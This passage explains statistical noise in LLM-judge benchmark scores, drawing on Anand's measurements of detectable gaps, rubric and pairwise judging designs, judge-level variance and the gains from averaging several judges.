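smallest detectable gap = 1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

With one judge and each benchmark's usual number of questions, this came to between 0.41 and 1.24 points on the 0-to-5 scale, or roughly 8 to 25 points out of 100. Anand then collected 60 improvements from published papers whose scales could be converted to the same range. The median improvement was 0.28 points.

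The most direct comparison is for MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended tasks, where all 17 reported improvements were below the smallest detectable gap of 0.54 points. The median improvement was 0.17 points. Of all 60 improvements, 60–73% were below the thresholds for the public benchmarks. Anand treats this range as an upper bound because most of those papers used other benchmarks whose noise nobody had measured. An improvement below the threshold may also be real, but the test can't distinguish it from noise.

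These scores already had six levels, so having more than two levels doesn't guarantee that scores will separate systems well. The design of the judging task mattered more. When Anand replaced a general rubric for MT-Bench with the benchmark's own prompt, the share of score variation due to real differences between systems rose from 4.8% to 8.4%, and the number of judges needed for a reliable ranking at 30 questions fell from 18 to 3. The benchmark's prompt uses a 1-to-10 scale, but it also has different instructions and gives the judge reference answers for some categories, so the improvement can't be credited to the extra levels alone.

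A binary choice between two responses did better still. Anand asked four judges to compare the tested system's response with one from a fixed baseline model and pick the better one. The judges differed much less in which systems they favoured, and one judge was enough for a reliable ranking. This task differs from a binary check against a gold answer, and it is biased by order, since a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first. Still, the result shows that a simple, well-defined question can separate systems better than a longer scale.

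Anand's MT-Bench figures imply that a judge's preference for particular systems has a standard deviation of about 0.17 points on the 0-to-5 scale, or 0.034 on a 0-to-1 scale. Adding this variation to the unpaired comparison of 0.55 against 0.45 in the first worked example lowers *z* from 2.4 to about 1.6, which is no longer significant. Even with unlimited questions, *z* would rise only to about 2.1.

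This estimate is probably pessimistic for judges with gold answers, because it comes from a general rubric for open-ended responses and a panel that included a deliberately weak judge. But a team that calculates its margin of error by resampling only its questions leaves this noise out. In Anand's data, such margins were too small by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8.

Averaging several judges reduces the problem. With three judges whose preferences are independent, *z* in the example would recover to about 2.0. Averaging would help less if the judges shared a bias, such as a preference for one style of answer, because it doesn't remove an error they all make.
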